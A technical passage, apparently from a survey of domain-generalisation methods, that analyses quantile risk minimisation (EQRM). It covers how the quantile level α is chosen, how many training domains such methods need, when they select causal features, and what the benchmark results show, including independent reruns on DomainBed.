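The multiplier Φ⁻¹(α) is 0 at α = 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9, 2.33 at 0.99 and 3.09 at 0.999. At α = 0.5, the developer minimises the average risk. Higher values add a growing penalty for variation between domains. Below 0.5 the multiplier is negative, so more variation lowers the formula's value, which a cautious developer is unlikely to want.

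V-REx also penalises variation. Its objective is the sum of the m training risks plus β times their variance, where the developer sets β. Setting β to zero gives ERM when the domains are the same size, and a very large β puts nearly all the emphasis on making the risks equal. Dividing the objective by m doesn't change which model minimises it, and gives

μ + (β/m) · σ².

For a given model, this equals the Gaussian form when (β/m)·σ² = Φ⁻¹(α)·σ, or

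β = m · Φ⁻¹(α) / σ.

Since σ differs between models, no single β corresponds to a given α. β also has to be adjusted to the scale of the loss. If a developer multiplies every loss by ten, μ and σ both grow tenfold, so the ranking at a given α stays the same. The variance grows a hundredfold, so β has to be divided by ten to keep the same ranking. α is therefore easier to set in advance and to carry over from one task to another.

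### Choosing among three finished models

The Gaussian form can also rank models that already exist. Suppose a developer has three candidates and has measured their risks on five domains.

| Model | Risks on the five domains | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.50 in every domain | 0.50 | 0 |

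Model A is the best of the three in four domains and very poor in the fifth. Their estimated α-quantile risks are:

| α | A | B | C | Model picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.460 | 0.500 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.592 | 0.471 | 0.500 | B |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.480 | 0.500 | B |
| 0.99 | 1.063 | 0.497 | 0.500 | B |
| 0.999 | 1.281 | 0.509 | 0.500 | C |

A and B tie when 0.40 + 0.285z = 0.46 + 0.016z, where z = Φ⁻¹(α), so z ≈ 0.22 and α ≈ 0.59. B and C tie at z ≈ 2.53, or α ≈ 0.994. The developer therefore chooses A when α is below 0.59, B when it is between 0.59 and 0.994, and C when it is higher. With V-REx's objective, the choice switches from A to B at β ≈ 3.7 and from B to C at β = 800.

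B has a lower risk than C in all five domains, so both the average and the worst observed risk favour B over C. C wins at very high α only because the formula extends B's small variation far beyond anything in the data. Choosing C makes sense only if the developer has concluded that new domains may differ from one another much more than these five do. The formula can also give estimates outside the possible range, as its 1.063 for A would be if the risks were error rates.

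The thresholds also depend on how the developer estimates the risk distribution:

| Estimator | A wins up to about | B wins up to about |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.59 | 0.994 |
| Kernel density, Gaussian-optimal bandwidth | 0.65 | 0.989 |
| Kernel density, Silverman's rule | 0.80 | 0.993 |
| No smoothing | 0.80 | 1 (C never wins) |

At α = 0.7, two of these estimators pick A and the other two pick B. The difference comes from A's one bad domain, which greatly increases its standard deviation but doesn't change its IQR. So with five domains, the choice of estimator can matter as much as a fairly large change in α, even though α is the only number in the QRM objective.

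### Training with the objective and ranking with it

Eastwood and colleagues use QRM mainly as a training objective rather than to rank trained models. Suppose model A were still in training, with the Gaussian estimator and α = 0.9. ERM on domains of equal size would give each domain a weight of 0.20 in the next gradient step. EQRM would give them weights of −0.02, 0.03, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.76, in order of increasing risk. Most of the step would go towards reducing the risk in the worst domain, and the small negative weight would push the risk in the best domain slightly upwards. Training this way would produce a new model, perhaps better than all three candidates.

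Ranking can't produce a new model, so if every candidate relies on the same spurious feature, no value of α will help. But ranking takes little compute, works for models from any training method, and can use measures such as the error rate that are unsuited to gradient-based training. Eastwood and colleagues note that risk distributions are useful for analysing trained models, whatever algorithm produced them. Developers who train with EQRM still have to choose α, the learning rate and when to stop.

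In both uses, the trained model depends on the training domains, so its risks there don't follow the same distribution as its risks in new domains. For example, a model trained on five hospitals may have low and very similar risks at those five, even on held-out patients, and a much higher risk elsewhere. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) makes this objection to QRM.

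A developer with enough domains can avoid the problem by ranking candidates only on their risks in domains that none of them trained on. To compare settings rather than finished models, the developer can use leave-one-domain-out validation and take a quantile of the held-out risks instead of their average.

### How many domains it takes

For training, Eastwood and colleagues prove a bound that answers the objection in principle. It covers every model that training could produce, including the one it does produce. With high probability, all of these models have a true quantile, at a level slightly below α, that is at most slightly higher than their estimated α-quantile.

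The gap in risk shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, while the gap in α shrinks only as the number of domains grows. Adding more patients from the same hospitals therefore does not reduce the gap in α. The bound requires the domains to be independent draws from Q but assumes nothing about the type of shift.

In numbers, the bound is very weak. The part of its failure probability that comes from having too few domains is

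8 · K · exp( −m·ε²/64 ),

where ε is the gap in α, apart from a further error that smoothing adds, and K counts the clearly different risk distributions that the models can produce. Even if K were 1, getting this below 5% with a gap of 0.1 would take about 32,500 domains. With fewer than 325, the gap would have to be larger than 1, which makes the bound meaningless.

Bounds like this are usually far too pessimistic, so EQRM may still work with few domains, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Eastwood and colleagues say that with few domains α still controls how cautious the model is, but its interpretation is less precise. In a simulated regression with 1,000 domains, each α they tried gave the lowest risk at the matching true quantile. Their quantile estimates were less accurate with fewer domains.

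If a developer fixes a model in advance and tests it on n independently drawn domains, its risk on each one has a 90% chance of falling below its true 0.9-quantile risk. All n risks therefore fall below that quantile with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five domains. The highest of the five risks reaches the true 0.9-quantile only 41% of the time and otherwise underestimates it.

Statisticians call this reasoning Wilks' formula. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) uses it to work out how many measurements a contaminated site needs. The formula works for a distribution of any shape, as *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) explains, so the developer doesn't have to assume the risks are Gaussian.

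| True quantile | Chance that the worst of 3 domains reaches it | Chance that the worst of 5 reaches it | Domains needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 97% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 58% | 76% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 41% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 14% | 23% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 5% | 299 |

The first column of chances applies to the tissue data, which have three training hospitals. Three hospitals provide a fair amount of information about the typical case but very little about the worst tenth. A developer who uses the second-worst domain to avoid depending on a single outlier needs 46 domains for the 0.9-quantile.

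Choosing among many models requires more domains, because the best-scoring model may have done well by chance in the domains sampled. Suppose a developer has 600 candidates, as in the activity-recognition study, and wants 95% confidence that every model's worst observed risk is at least as high as its 0.9-quantile. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 600, which raises the number of domains required from 29 to 90.

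Some fields can get this many datasets easily. *Manifold meta-learning for reduced-complexity neural system identification* (2025) uses a similar argument to bound a model's performance on a new dataset, and notes that a simulator can often generate the independent datasets the bound requires. A developer who needs labelled slides from 90 hospitals can't generate them this way.

Dwork and colleagues instead fix an acceptable error rate and ask how many training domains a learner needs to find a model whose error exceeds that rate in only a small share of new domains. Their method picks the model with the lowest error on its worst training domain. They assume that at least one available model stays below the acceptable error rate in every domain by some margin. The share of domains where the chosen model fails then shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of training domains.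 The number d is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some model does well on the first group and badly on the second.

Doubling the number of domains therefore roughly halves the share of failures. In Eastwood and colleagues' bound, halving the gap in α takes at least four times as many domains. The better rate assumes that a uniformly good model exists. It also depends on d, which is 1 when the domains are all similar in a certain sense but can be large when the class of models is flexible. Dwork and colleagues show that no method can do much better in general, so the need for many domains isn't just a weakness of EQRM.

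Other researchers have raised the same concern. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019), which predates QRM, argued that estimates of risk over a distribution of domains are uninformative with a practical number of training domains. That argument concerned the average risk, and an upper quantile is harder to estimate than an average. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* adds that kernel density estimation is difficult with few domains, whereas its own method needs only two. However, being able to run on two domains doesn't mean that the method learns anything about the worst tenth of domains.

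### If the next domain is not a random draw

These numbers all assume that the training and test domains are independent draws from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues accept that this is rarely true, since hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers. They suggest changing how developers collect data. A developer would pick 100 US hospitals at random, label data from each, train with the desired α and deploy the model to all US hospitals, where it should succeed with a probability of about α. They admit that this may look expensive and slow, and that new hospitals could undermine this approach.

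For a model fixed in advance, 100 hospitals would be enough to put an upper limit on the 0.9-quantile of risk, because the fifth-worst of the 100 risks is at or above the true quantile with 98% confidence. They would not be enough for the 0.99-quantile, since even the worst risk is at or above it with only 63% confidence. These figures may not hold for the proposed model, which trains on the same 100 hospitals. A safer plan would be to train on 71 hospitals and check the final model on the other 29. The worst risk among the 29 would then be an upper limit on the 0.9-quantile with 95% confidence, however the model was trained on the 71.

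Another advantage of the proposal is that a developer can make its random-sampling assumption true by choosing hospitals at random, at least among hospitals that already exist. The usual alternative is to assume that only certain kinds of shift can occur. Eastwood and colleagues argue that such assumptions are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what causes the shifts.

The calculation can fail without random sampling. Related domains provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If ten hospitals buy their stain from two suppliers, they provide closer to two observations than ten of how staining affects the model. The test domains may also be systematically harder than the training domains, in which case the failure rate will exceed 1 − α. Eastwood and colleagues raise this possibility for the wildlife-camera data in WILDS, where the test domains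 tend to be harder. A hospital in another country, or one with a new type of scanner, may lie outside Q, and the α-quantile then gives no information about the model's risk there.

Even with perfect sampling, α is a share of domains. If small hospitals count as much as large ones, a model that succeeds at 90% of hospitals could still fail for far more than 10% of patients.

A high α can still lead to a good choice when the assumption is false, as in Colored MNIST. The colour model's two training error rates, 20% and 10%, have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.071, while the shape model's are both 25%. Under the Gaussian form, the rule picks the shape model once 0.15 + 0.071z exceeds 0.25, which happens at α ≈ 0.92. A developer who set α to 0.95 would pick the right model. But the colour model's error in the test domain is 90%, more than ten standard deviations above its mean, and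 the fitted distribution gives such a domain almost no probability. The developer therefore can't read 0.95 as a probability of success, because here it only sets how heavily the rule penalises variation.

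## What very cautious settings select: equal risk and causal features

As α approaches 1, quantile risk minimisation selects a model whose risks are equal across the training domains, if one is available. The shape model on Colored MNIST is an example. Depending on how the domains differ, such a model may be the causal model, which predicts the label only from its causes, or one that ignores the causes.

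### Why a high α equalises risks

An invariant-risk predictor is a model whose risk is the same in every domain. A minimal invariant-risk predictor has the lowest risk of all such models. This second requirement matters because a useless model can also have equal risks. In the linear example, a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 3 at every hospital, compared with 2 for the causal model.

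Eastwood and colleagues give a short proof for the Gaussian form. Suppose that an equal-risk model with risk μ₀ is available. Its standard deviation is zero, so its estimated quantile is μ₀ at every α. The selected model, with mean risk μ and standard deviation σ, must do at least as well:

μ + z·σ ≤ μ₀, where z = Φ⁻¹(α).

When α is above 0.5, z is positive, so μ can't exceed μ₀. If the loss is never negative, μ is at least zero, and rearranging gives

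σ ≤ (μ₀ − μ)/z ≤ μ₀/z.

As α approaches 1, z grows without limit and σ shrinks to zero, so the selected model's risks become equal. Their shared level is no higher than that of the best equal-risk model.

The bound tightens slowly as α approaches 1. At α = 0.999 it still allows a standard deviation of about a third of μ₀. Lowering that limit to a tenth of μ₀ requires z = 10, which means setting α within about 10⁻²³ of 1. With a short list of finished models, the switch can come much earlier, as it did for model C at α ≈ 0.994.

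### When the equal-risk model is the causal one

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the causal model is the only minimal invariant-risk predictor under these conditions:

- The label is a linear function of the observed features plus noise, Y = βᵀX + N, and the candidates are all linear models.
- The loss is squared error.
- The causal model, with coefficients β, has the same risk in every domain.
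- The domains vary enough to rule out every other solution to the equations below.

For a model with coefficients b, write x = β − b. Its prediction error is xᵀX + N, so its risk in domain d exceeds the causal model's risk by

D_d(x) = xᵀ E_d[XXᵀ] x + 2xᵀ E_d[NX].

The first term is never negative, but the second can be if some features are effects of the label, because those features carry information about the noise N. This is how a non-causal model can beat the causal one.

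The causal model has equal risks and an excess of zero. A minimal invariant-risk predictor must therefore have the same excess in every domain, and that excess can't be above zero. Under the last condition in the list, x = 0 is the only solution, so b equals β.

That condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so the theorem is useful only if recognisable kinds of data satisfy it. The condition holds, for example, when there is a baseline domain and, for each feature that is an effect of the label, another domain where that feature is shifted by a constant. The remaining features only need to vary enough for ordinary regression to separate their influences. The corresponding theorem for V-REx requires three separate interventions on every feature. Even the weaker requirement is demanding, since a disease that affects ten laboratory readings would require data from eleven suitably different hospitals.

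### How the answer depends on what changes

The linear example shows what happens when the conditions fail. Let v be the variance of the risk factor X1, u the variance of the noise in the severity Y, and s the variance of the noise in the laboratory reading X2. The risk is then

R = v·(b1 + b2 − 1)² + u·(b2 − 1)² + s·b2².

If one of these variances changes freely between domains, the risk stays equal only if the bracket multiplied by that variance is zero. The table starts from v = 1, u = 2 and s = 1, and gives the risk at those values.

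| What changes between domains | Weight on X1 (cause) | Weight on X2 (effect) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise in Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of X1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Variance of X1 and noise in X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Variance of X1 and noise in Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise in X2 and noise in Y | No equal-risk model | | |
| All three | No equal-risk model | | |

If only the equipment differs between hospitals, a very high α selects the causal model. If only the noise in Y differs, for instance because unmeasured causes of the disease vary more in some places, a very high α selects the anti-causal model, which predicts severity from its effect alone. The theorem doesn't apply in this second case because the causal model's risk, u, differs between hospitals.

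When only the variance of X1 changes, the risk formula from Eastwood and colleagues implies that the most cautious setting selects a mixture of the causal and anti-causal models. The weights must add up to 1, and the remaining risk, u·(1 − b2)² + s·b2², is lowest at b2 = u/(u + s). Eastwood and colleagues instead say that the causal model is selected if s is larger than u and the anti-causal model if u is larger, but under their formula the larger noise only determines which feature gets more weight. The mixture is also the best in-distribution fit, so the most cautious setting and ordinary validation select the same model here.

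With few domains, a model's risks can also be equal by coincidence, so equal risks don't show that its risk will be stable elsewhere. Suppose one hospital has u = 2 and s = 1, and another has u = 1 and s = 2. A model with half its weight on each feature has a risk of 0.75 at both. At a third hospital, where u and s are both 4, its risk is 2.

### Equal risks or equal functions

IRM requires the same optimal prediction function in every domain but lets the size of the errors vary. In the linear example, the best prediction from X1 alone is X1 itself even when the noise in Y changes. IRM can therefore still find the causal model in that case, while EQRM and V-REx select the anti-causal one.

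Requiring equal functions doesn't always identify the causes either. When only the variance of X1 changes, the best regression on both features has weights of 1/3 and 2/3 at every hospital, so it meets IRM's requirement. It also has lower risk than the causal model. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes more generally that methods relying only on equal coefficients may accept more sets of features, and so need stronger conditions to identify the causes.

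Eastwood and colleagues conclude that equal functions suit a researcher who wants to find causes, while equal risks suit a developer who wants stable performance. If the noise in Y can grow without limit, the causal model's risk can too, while the anti-causal model's risk stays at s. At a hospital where u = 10 and s = 1, the causal model has a risk of 10 and the anti-causal model has a risk of 1, close to the lowest possible risk of 0.91.

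This makes the anti-causal model safer only against the kind of change seen in training. If the next hospital has u = 2 but noisy equipment with s = 10, the anti-causal model's risk is 10 and the causal model's is 2. Data from training hospitals with equally good equipment would not have revealed this weakness.

### Do causal features do better in practice?

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models trained on causal features with models trained on all available features. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and chose the causal features themselves. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the training domain and in new ones. The causal models' accuracy also fell by at least as much between domains. They also tried algorithms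 that search for causes automatically, but these either failed to run or chose features that did no better.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that many non-causal features in these data were stable, so models benefited from using them. It adds that the relation between the label and several supposedly causal features changed between domains. On this view, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal methods didn't hold in these data, and leaves open whether causal models generalise better when those assumptions hold.

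Both positions fit the linear example, where dropping the laboratory reading helps only if s rises above 4. But the reply doesn't help a developer much, because features that look causal to a careful researcher may still fail the assumptions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ERM often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. The training domains usually don't determine which features are invariant, and a model restricted to invariant features may predict poorly. Some compromises, such as anchor regression, keep part of the unstable information by assuming that shifts are bounded.

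### Choosing a method by the causal structure

A developer who knows how the data arise, at least in part, can use this to choose a kind of invariance. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) studies shifts in which a nuisance factor affects the inputs but not the label. One example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs taken at 11 clinics in Thailand. The lighting affects the photograph but doesn't cause the disease. The two may still be associated, for instance if staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, and the strength of this association may differ between clinics.

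If an unobserved common cause produces the association, and only that cause's distribution changes between domains, three families of causal structure are possible. Each implies a different condition on the model's internal features.

| Structure | Example | What should be the same in every domain | What follows for a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the features | Eye disease and photographs | Distribution of internal features among cases with the same label | Risk changes only with the label frequencies |
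| Confounded descendant: the stable features cause the label | Disease and a mix of tests for its causes and effects | Distribution of the label, given the internal features | The same predictor remains optimal |
| Confounded outcome: a hidden factor also affects the label directly | Whether readers find a review helpful | Overall distribution of internal features | No guarantee without further assumptions |

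IRM approximates the condition for the confounded-descendant structure, and CORAL is one of the methods suited to confounded outcomes. Enforcing the wrong condition can make a model rely more on the nuisance factor. Wang and Veitch regard quantile risk minimisation as complementary to these methods, since it assumes that test domains aren't too different from the training domains.

They show how a mismatch hurts accuracy using a simplified Colored MNIST with two binary features. One feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. The other agrees 80% to 95% of the time in four training domains but only 10% in the test domain. They also made the label frequencies differ between training domains. When they changed these frequencies directly, which is an anti-causal shift, IRM kept using the misleading feature. The outputs they report imply a test accuracy of 42.5%, when 75% was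 possible. Reweighting each domain to the same label frequencies fixed the problem.

They then produced the same imbalance by changing the stable feature, which caused the label. Plain IRM now worked, while the reweighted version gave the same output for every input. Whether IRM worked here depended on label rebalancing, which many developers do routinely and often don't report.

### What the user has to know

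To choose this way, the developer needs to know whether the label causes the features or the reverse, and how hidden factors affect them. Data alone may not reveal this. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that the relation between inputs and labels can change because of a new causal mechanism, a hidden factor or biased selection of patients. These can look the same statistically but need different remedies. *Moment Alignment* (2025) adds that unobserved confounders make assumptions about causal structure hard to verify. Wang and Veitch leave open how often real shifts have the invariant structure they assume.

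In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to remove this burden by inferring the structure from the data. Their method measures how badly the model's internal features violate each of the three conditions and gives most weight to the least-violated condition. On synthetic data from three domains, it identified the structure in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 examples, but with 500 examples it identified the anti-causal structure in only 68% of runs.

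The results on real images are less convincing. On PACS, the selected structure depended on which domain Behnam and Wang held out, and none of the three conditions held exactly. The method averaged 64.3% accuracy, against 62.2% for ERM, but they used test-domain labels to choose the penalty strength. They had also frozen the pretrained image network, and when they trained the whole network in one of the four splits, the advantage disappeared.

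On Colored MNIST, the method selected the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs, but its accuracy was only 45.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A competing method that always enforces the anti-causal condition scored 10.3%. Evidently, a method can select the right condition and still perform poorly if training doesn't produce a model that satisfies it.

These conditions can also help a developer choose among trained models. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that selecting models by measures of conditional independence worked better than by validation accuracy. Such a rule needs labels only from the training domains, but it depends on choosing the right independence condition.

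Data augmentation requires developers to know which factors are a nuisance, but not the causal structure. If they know that lighting is a nuisance, for example, they can vary the brightness of the training photographs. Wang and Veitch prove that training a model to give the same internal features for every altered version works for all three structures, if the alterations cover every possible value of the nuisance factor and leave the relevant content unchanged. In practice, alterations rarely cover every value, and some change the content. Altering a bird's colour, for example, may make it look like another species.

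A developer with partial causal knowledge may be left with several possible sets of invariant features. A few labelled target examples can then help to choose between the resulting models. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows roughly as log(K)/Δ, where K is the number of candidate models and Δ is the gap in target risk between the best and the second best. This assumes plenty of training data and a limited shift in the inputs. With ordinary cross-validation, the number may grow as 1/Δ².

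In the linear example, the causal model and the best in-distribution fit differ in risk by 2.67 at s = 10 and by 0.44 at the milder shift, s = 3. Telling them apart at s = 3 would take about six times as many labels as at s = 10 with the more efficient procedure, and perhaps 36 times as many with cross-validation.

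## How quantile risk minimisation was tested, and how α was chosen

Setting α should take less knowledge than choosing a causal condition, since the developer only has to decide what share of domains the model may perform poorly on. Eastwood and colleagues tested EQRM on simulated data, Colored MNIST, two WILDS datasets and five DomainBed datasets, but they didn't always set α the same way.

| Data | Training domains | Values of α | What decided between them |
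|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | 1,000 | Several, up to nearly 1 | Nothing; they report each value separately |
| Colored MNIST | 2 | 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | Labelled data from the test domain |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 243 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.90, 0.99 | Nothing; they report each value separately |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 44,930 | The same five | Nothing; they report each value separately |
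| DomainBed | 3 or 5 | Random, from 0.5 to 0.99 | Held-out data from the training domains |

All of these experiments use the quantile for training, so they are only indirect evidence about ranking finished models.

### Simulated regression

The simulation uses the linear model from the earlier examples, and only the noise in the effect, X2, differs between domains. Eastwood and colleagues drew the noise's standard deviation from a known distribution, so they could check every model against the true risk quantiles. The model trained with each α had the lowest risk at the α-quantile, and the weights moved towards those of the causal model as α approached 1.

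The test conditions were close to ideal, since the 1,000 domains were drawn independently, each had 200,000 examples, and the test domains came from the same source. The experiment confirms that the algorithm achieves its objective without validation data when the assumptions hold.

### Colored MNIST

Here Eastwood and colleagues aimed to train a network that ignores colour. They started each network from random weights or from the weights reached after 400 steps of ordinary ERM training. The table shows average test accuracy over ten random seeds.

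| Method | From random weights | After ERM pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| GroupDRO | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| IRM | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| EQRM | 53.4% | 71.4% |

An ERM network trained on grey digits, which have no colour to rely on, scored 72.1%. With pretraining, EQRM came within a percentage point of that score and tied with V-REx. Pretraining raised EQRM's score by 18 points, so α was not the only setting that mattered.

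The five values of α were so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish them from it. Eastwood and colleagues therefore worked with the logarithm of 1 − α and the approximation

Φ⁻¹(α) ≈ √( −2 ln(1 − α) ).

Taken literally, even the lowest of the five α values allows only one bad domain in about 10⁴³, a rate nobody could estimate from two training domains. In the Gaussian form, the five values multiply the standard deviation by between 14 and 45. At these values, α is effectively a penalty weight, much like β in V-REx, whose tested values ranged from 50 to 5,000.

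In the earlier calculation on this dataset, an α of only about 0.92 was enough, but that calculation compared two finished models. A network in training can also learn any mixture of colour and shape, which is probably why removing colour altogether takes a much heavier penalty. By the bound in the previous section, the standard deviation of the risks can still reach 7% of the equal-risk model's risk with a multiplier of 14, and 2% with a multiplier of 45.

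Eastwood and colleagues used labelled data from the test domain both to set the range of these values and to choose among them. They say this is not ideal but hard to avoid on Colored MNIST. They also used test-domain labels to choose settings for the competing methods, so the comparison is fair, but a developer without such labels would have had no obvious reason to try an α of 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Wildlife cameras

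The iWildCam dataset is a much better test of α as a probability, because it has 243 training domains and 48 test domains. Each domain is one camera, and the model has to recognise 182 animal species. The table gives each model's mean risk over the test cameras and its risk at several quantiles.

| Model | Mean | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
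| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 2.12 | 2.66 | 4.50 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 0.46 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| EQRM, α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| EQRM, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

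A developer who fixed α in advance at 0.5 or above would have had a lower risk at the matching quantile with EQRM than with ERM or CORAL. At the 0.90 quantile, for instance, the risk was 1.81 with EQRM and 2.73 with ERM. GroupDRO, which is designed to reduce risk on the worst domain, had a higher risk on its worst test camera (5.54) than ERM did.

α and the quantile match less closely here than in the simulation. The matching α is the best of the five at only two levels, 0.90 and 0.99, although Eastwood and colleagues say that each α tends to optimise its own quantile. The model trained with α = 0.90 also has the lowest risk at the 0.50 and 0.75 quantiles, and the lowest mean risk. The model trained with α = 0.75 does worse on its worst camera than the one trained with α = 0.50.

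At α = 0.25, quantile risk minimisation did worse than ERM even on the 0.25-quantile risk, which it was meant to minimise (0.46 against 0.42). Its median risk was 2.70, against 0.76 for ERM. A low α directs training towards cameras on which the model already does well, so training probably neglected the others. Values of α below 0.5 look unusable in practice.

The small training batches are one likely reason for the loose match. Each step used 32 photographs from eight cameras, about four per camera. The algorithm was therefore estimating the spread of risk over 243 cameras from eight noisy risk estimates at a time, and part of the spread it measured came from the choice of photographs.

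The test figures are uncertain too. With 48 cameras, the 0.90 quantile depends on roughly the five worst, and the 0.99 quantile on the worst one or two. Neighbouring values of α could easily rank differently with another set of cameras.

It is also odd that EQRM beat ERM on mean risk, since the mean is closer to what ERM minimises. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than the training ones. Extra training may also have contributed. Every EQRM model started from an ERM model already trained for 12 epochs, then trained further at a learning rate chosen from seven candidates. Continuing to train the ERM model for as long, with the same choice of learning rates, would show how much of the gain comes from minimising the quantile.

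### Molecules, and the case for reporting quantiles

OGB-MolPCBA has far more domains (44,930 for training and 43,793 for testing) but only 3.6 molecules in each on average. ERM had the lowest mean risk, 0.051, and EQRM with α = 0.99 was close behind at 0.053, but EQRM did better on the quantiles.

| Model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.017 | 0.060 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
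| EQRM, α = 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 11.33 |
| EQRM, α = 0.90 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

The drop in worst-case risk from 16.04 to 7.16 is the largest improvement but probably the least reliable, because it concerns a single domain out of 43,793, likely with only a few molecules. The smaller improvements at the other quantiles rest on much more data. The most cautious setting, α = 0.99, had the lowest risk from the median upwards, rather than each α doing best at its own level. A developer who only cared about the typical domain would therefore also have done best with α = 0.99.

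Each domain has so few molecules that its measured risk is little more than the loss on a few individual molecules. A low quantile therefore reflects hard molecules as much as hard domains. The methods were indistinguishable on average precision, the usual measure for this dataset. ERM scored 27.3% on the test domains, and the five EQRM models scored between 27.1% and 27.4%.

Eastwood and colleagues use these two datasets to argue that researchers should test models on many domains and report the quantiles of the risk instead of a single average. They suggest that earlier comparisons found little progress over ERM because the progress was in the tails, where an average doesn't show it. They add that people could specify the quantile of interest in a medical application.

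The molecule data fit this argument, since ERM does better than EQRM on the mean but worse at the higher quantiles, but the camera data don't, because EQRM does better even on the mean. The protocol needs labels from many test domains, so researchers can use it to compare methods, but a developer without such labels can't use it to choose a model.

### DomainBed

The DomainBed datasets have only four or six domains, one of which serves as the test domain. Eastwood and colleagues say these are too few to compare quantiles meaningfully, so they report average accuracy over the choices of test domain.

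In the DomainBed experiments, the researchers tuned α like any other setting. For each test domain, they ran three searches. Each search tried 20 random combinations of α, learning rate, number of initial ERM steps and the other DomainBed settings, and kept the one that did best in validation. The five datasets have 22 test domains in total, so the reported average is based on 66 separate choices of α.

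| Method | Training-domain validation | Oracle validation | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 65.0% | 1.7 |
| EQRM | 64.1% | 65.1% | 1.0 |
| CORAL | 64.6% | 65.6% | 1.0 |

EQRM beats ERM by 0.8 points when settings are chosen by validation on the training domains, but by only 0.1 when they are chosen using test labels. The best models in the two searches were about equally good, and validation on the training domains came closer to finding the best one for EQRM than for ERM. EQRM's smaller gap between the two selection methods can't be credited to α, because CORAL, which has no quantile, had the same gap and was more accurate than EQRM under both methods.

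The gap between the two validation methods was also much larger than average on TerraIncognita, another wildlife-camera dataset, where EQRM scored 47.8% under training-domain validation and 52.2% under oracle validation. On the other four datasets, the difference was less than a point in either direction.

The procedure works against the purpose of α, because it sets the level of caution using a score that does not reward caution.

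### Independent reruns

Eastwood and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from existing DomainBed tables instead of running them again alongside EQRM. Small differences in the set-up could account for a lead of less than a point, so reruns by other researchers matter. (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, reprints the original DomainBed numbers and adds no new evidence on this point.)

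Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, ran 13 existing methods under one protocol on four of the five datasets.

| Dataset | EQRM, original | ERM, original | EQRM, rerun | ERM, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 86.5% | 85.5% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| VLCS | 77.8% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 66.5% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.8% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 49.0% |
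| Average of the four | 69.9% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 68.7% |

EQRM's one-point lead became a deficit of 0.6 points, though without the TerraIncognita dataset it would still have been slightly ahead. CORAL, which beat EQRM in the original results, fell to 66.9%, also mainly because of TerraIncognita. Chen and Seghouane used fixed training settings instead of searching for new ones for each method, so their results may reflect EQRM at standard settings more than EQRM with a well-chosen α. They also compared it with two methods of their own. Even so, the methods' ranking changed so easily that they are probably about equally good on these data.

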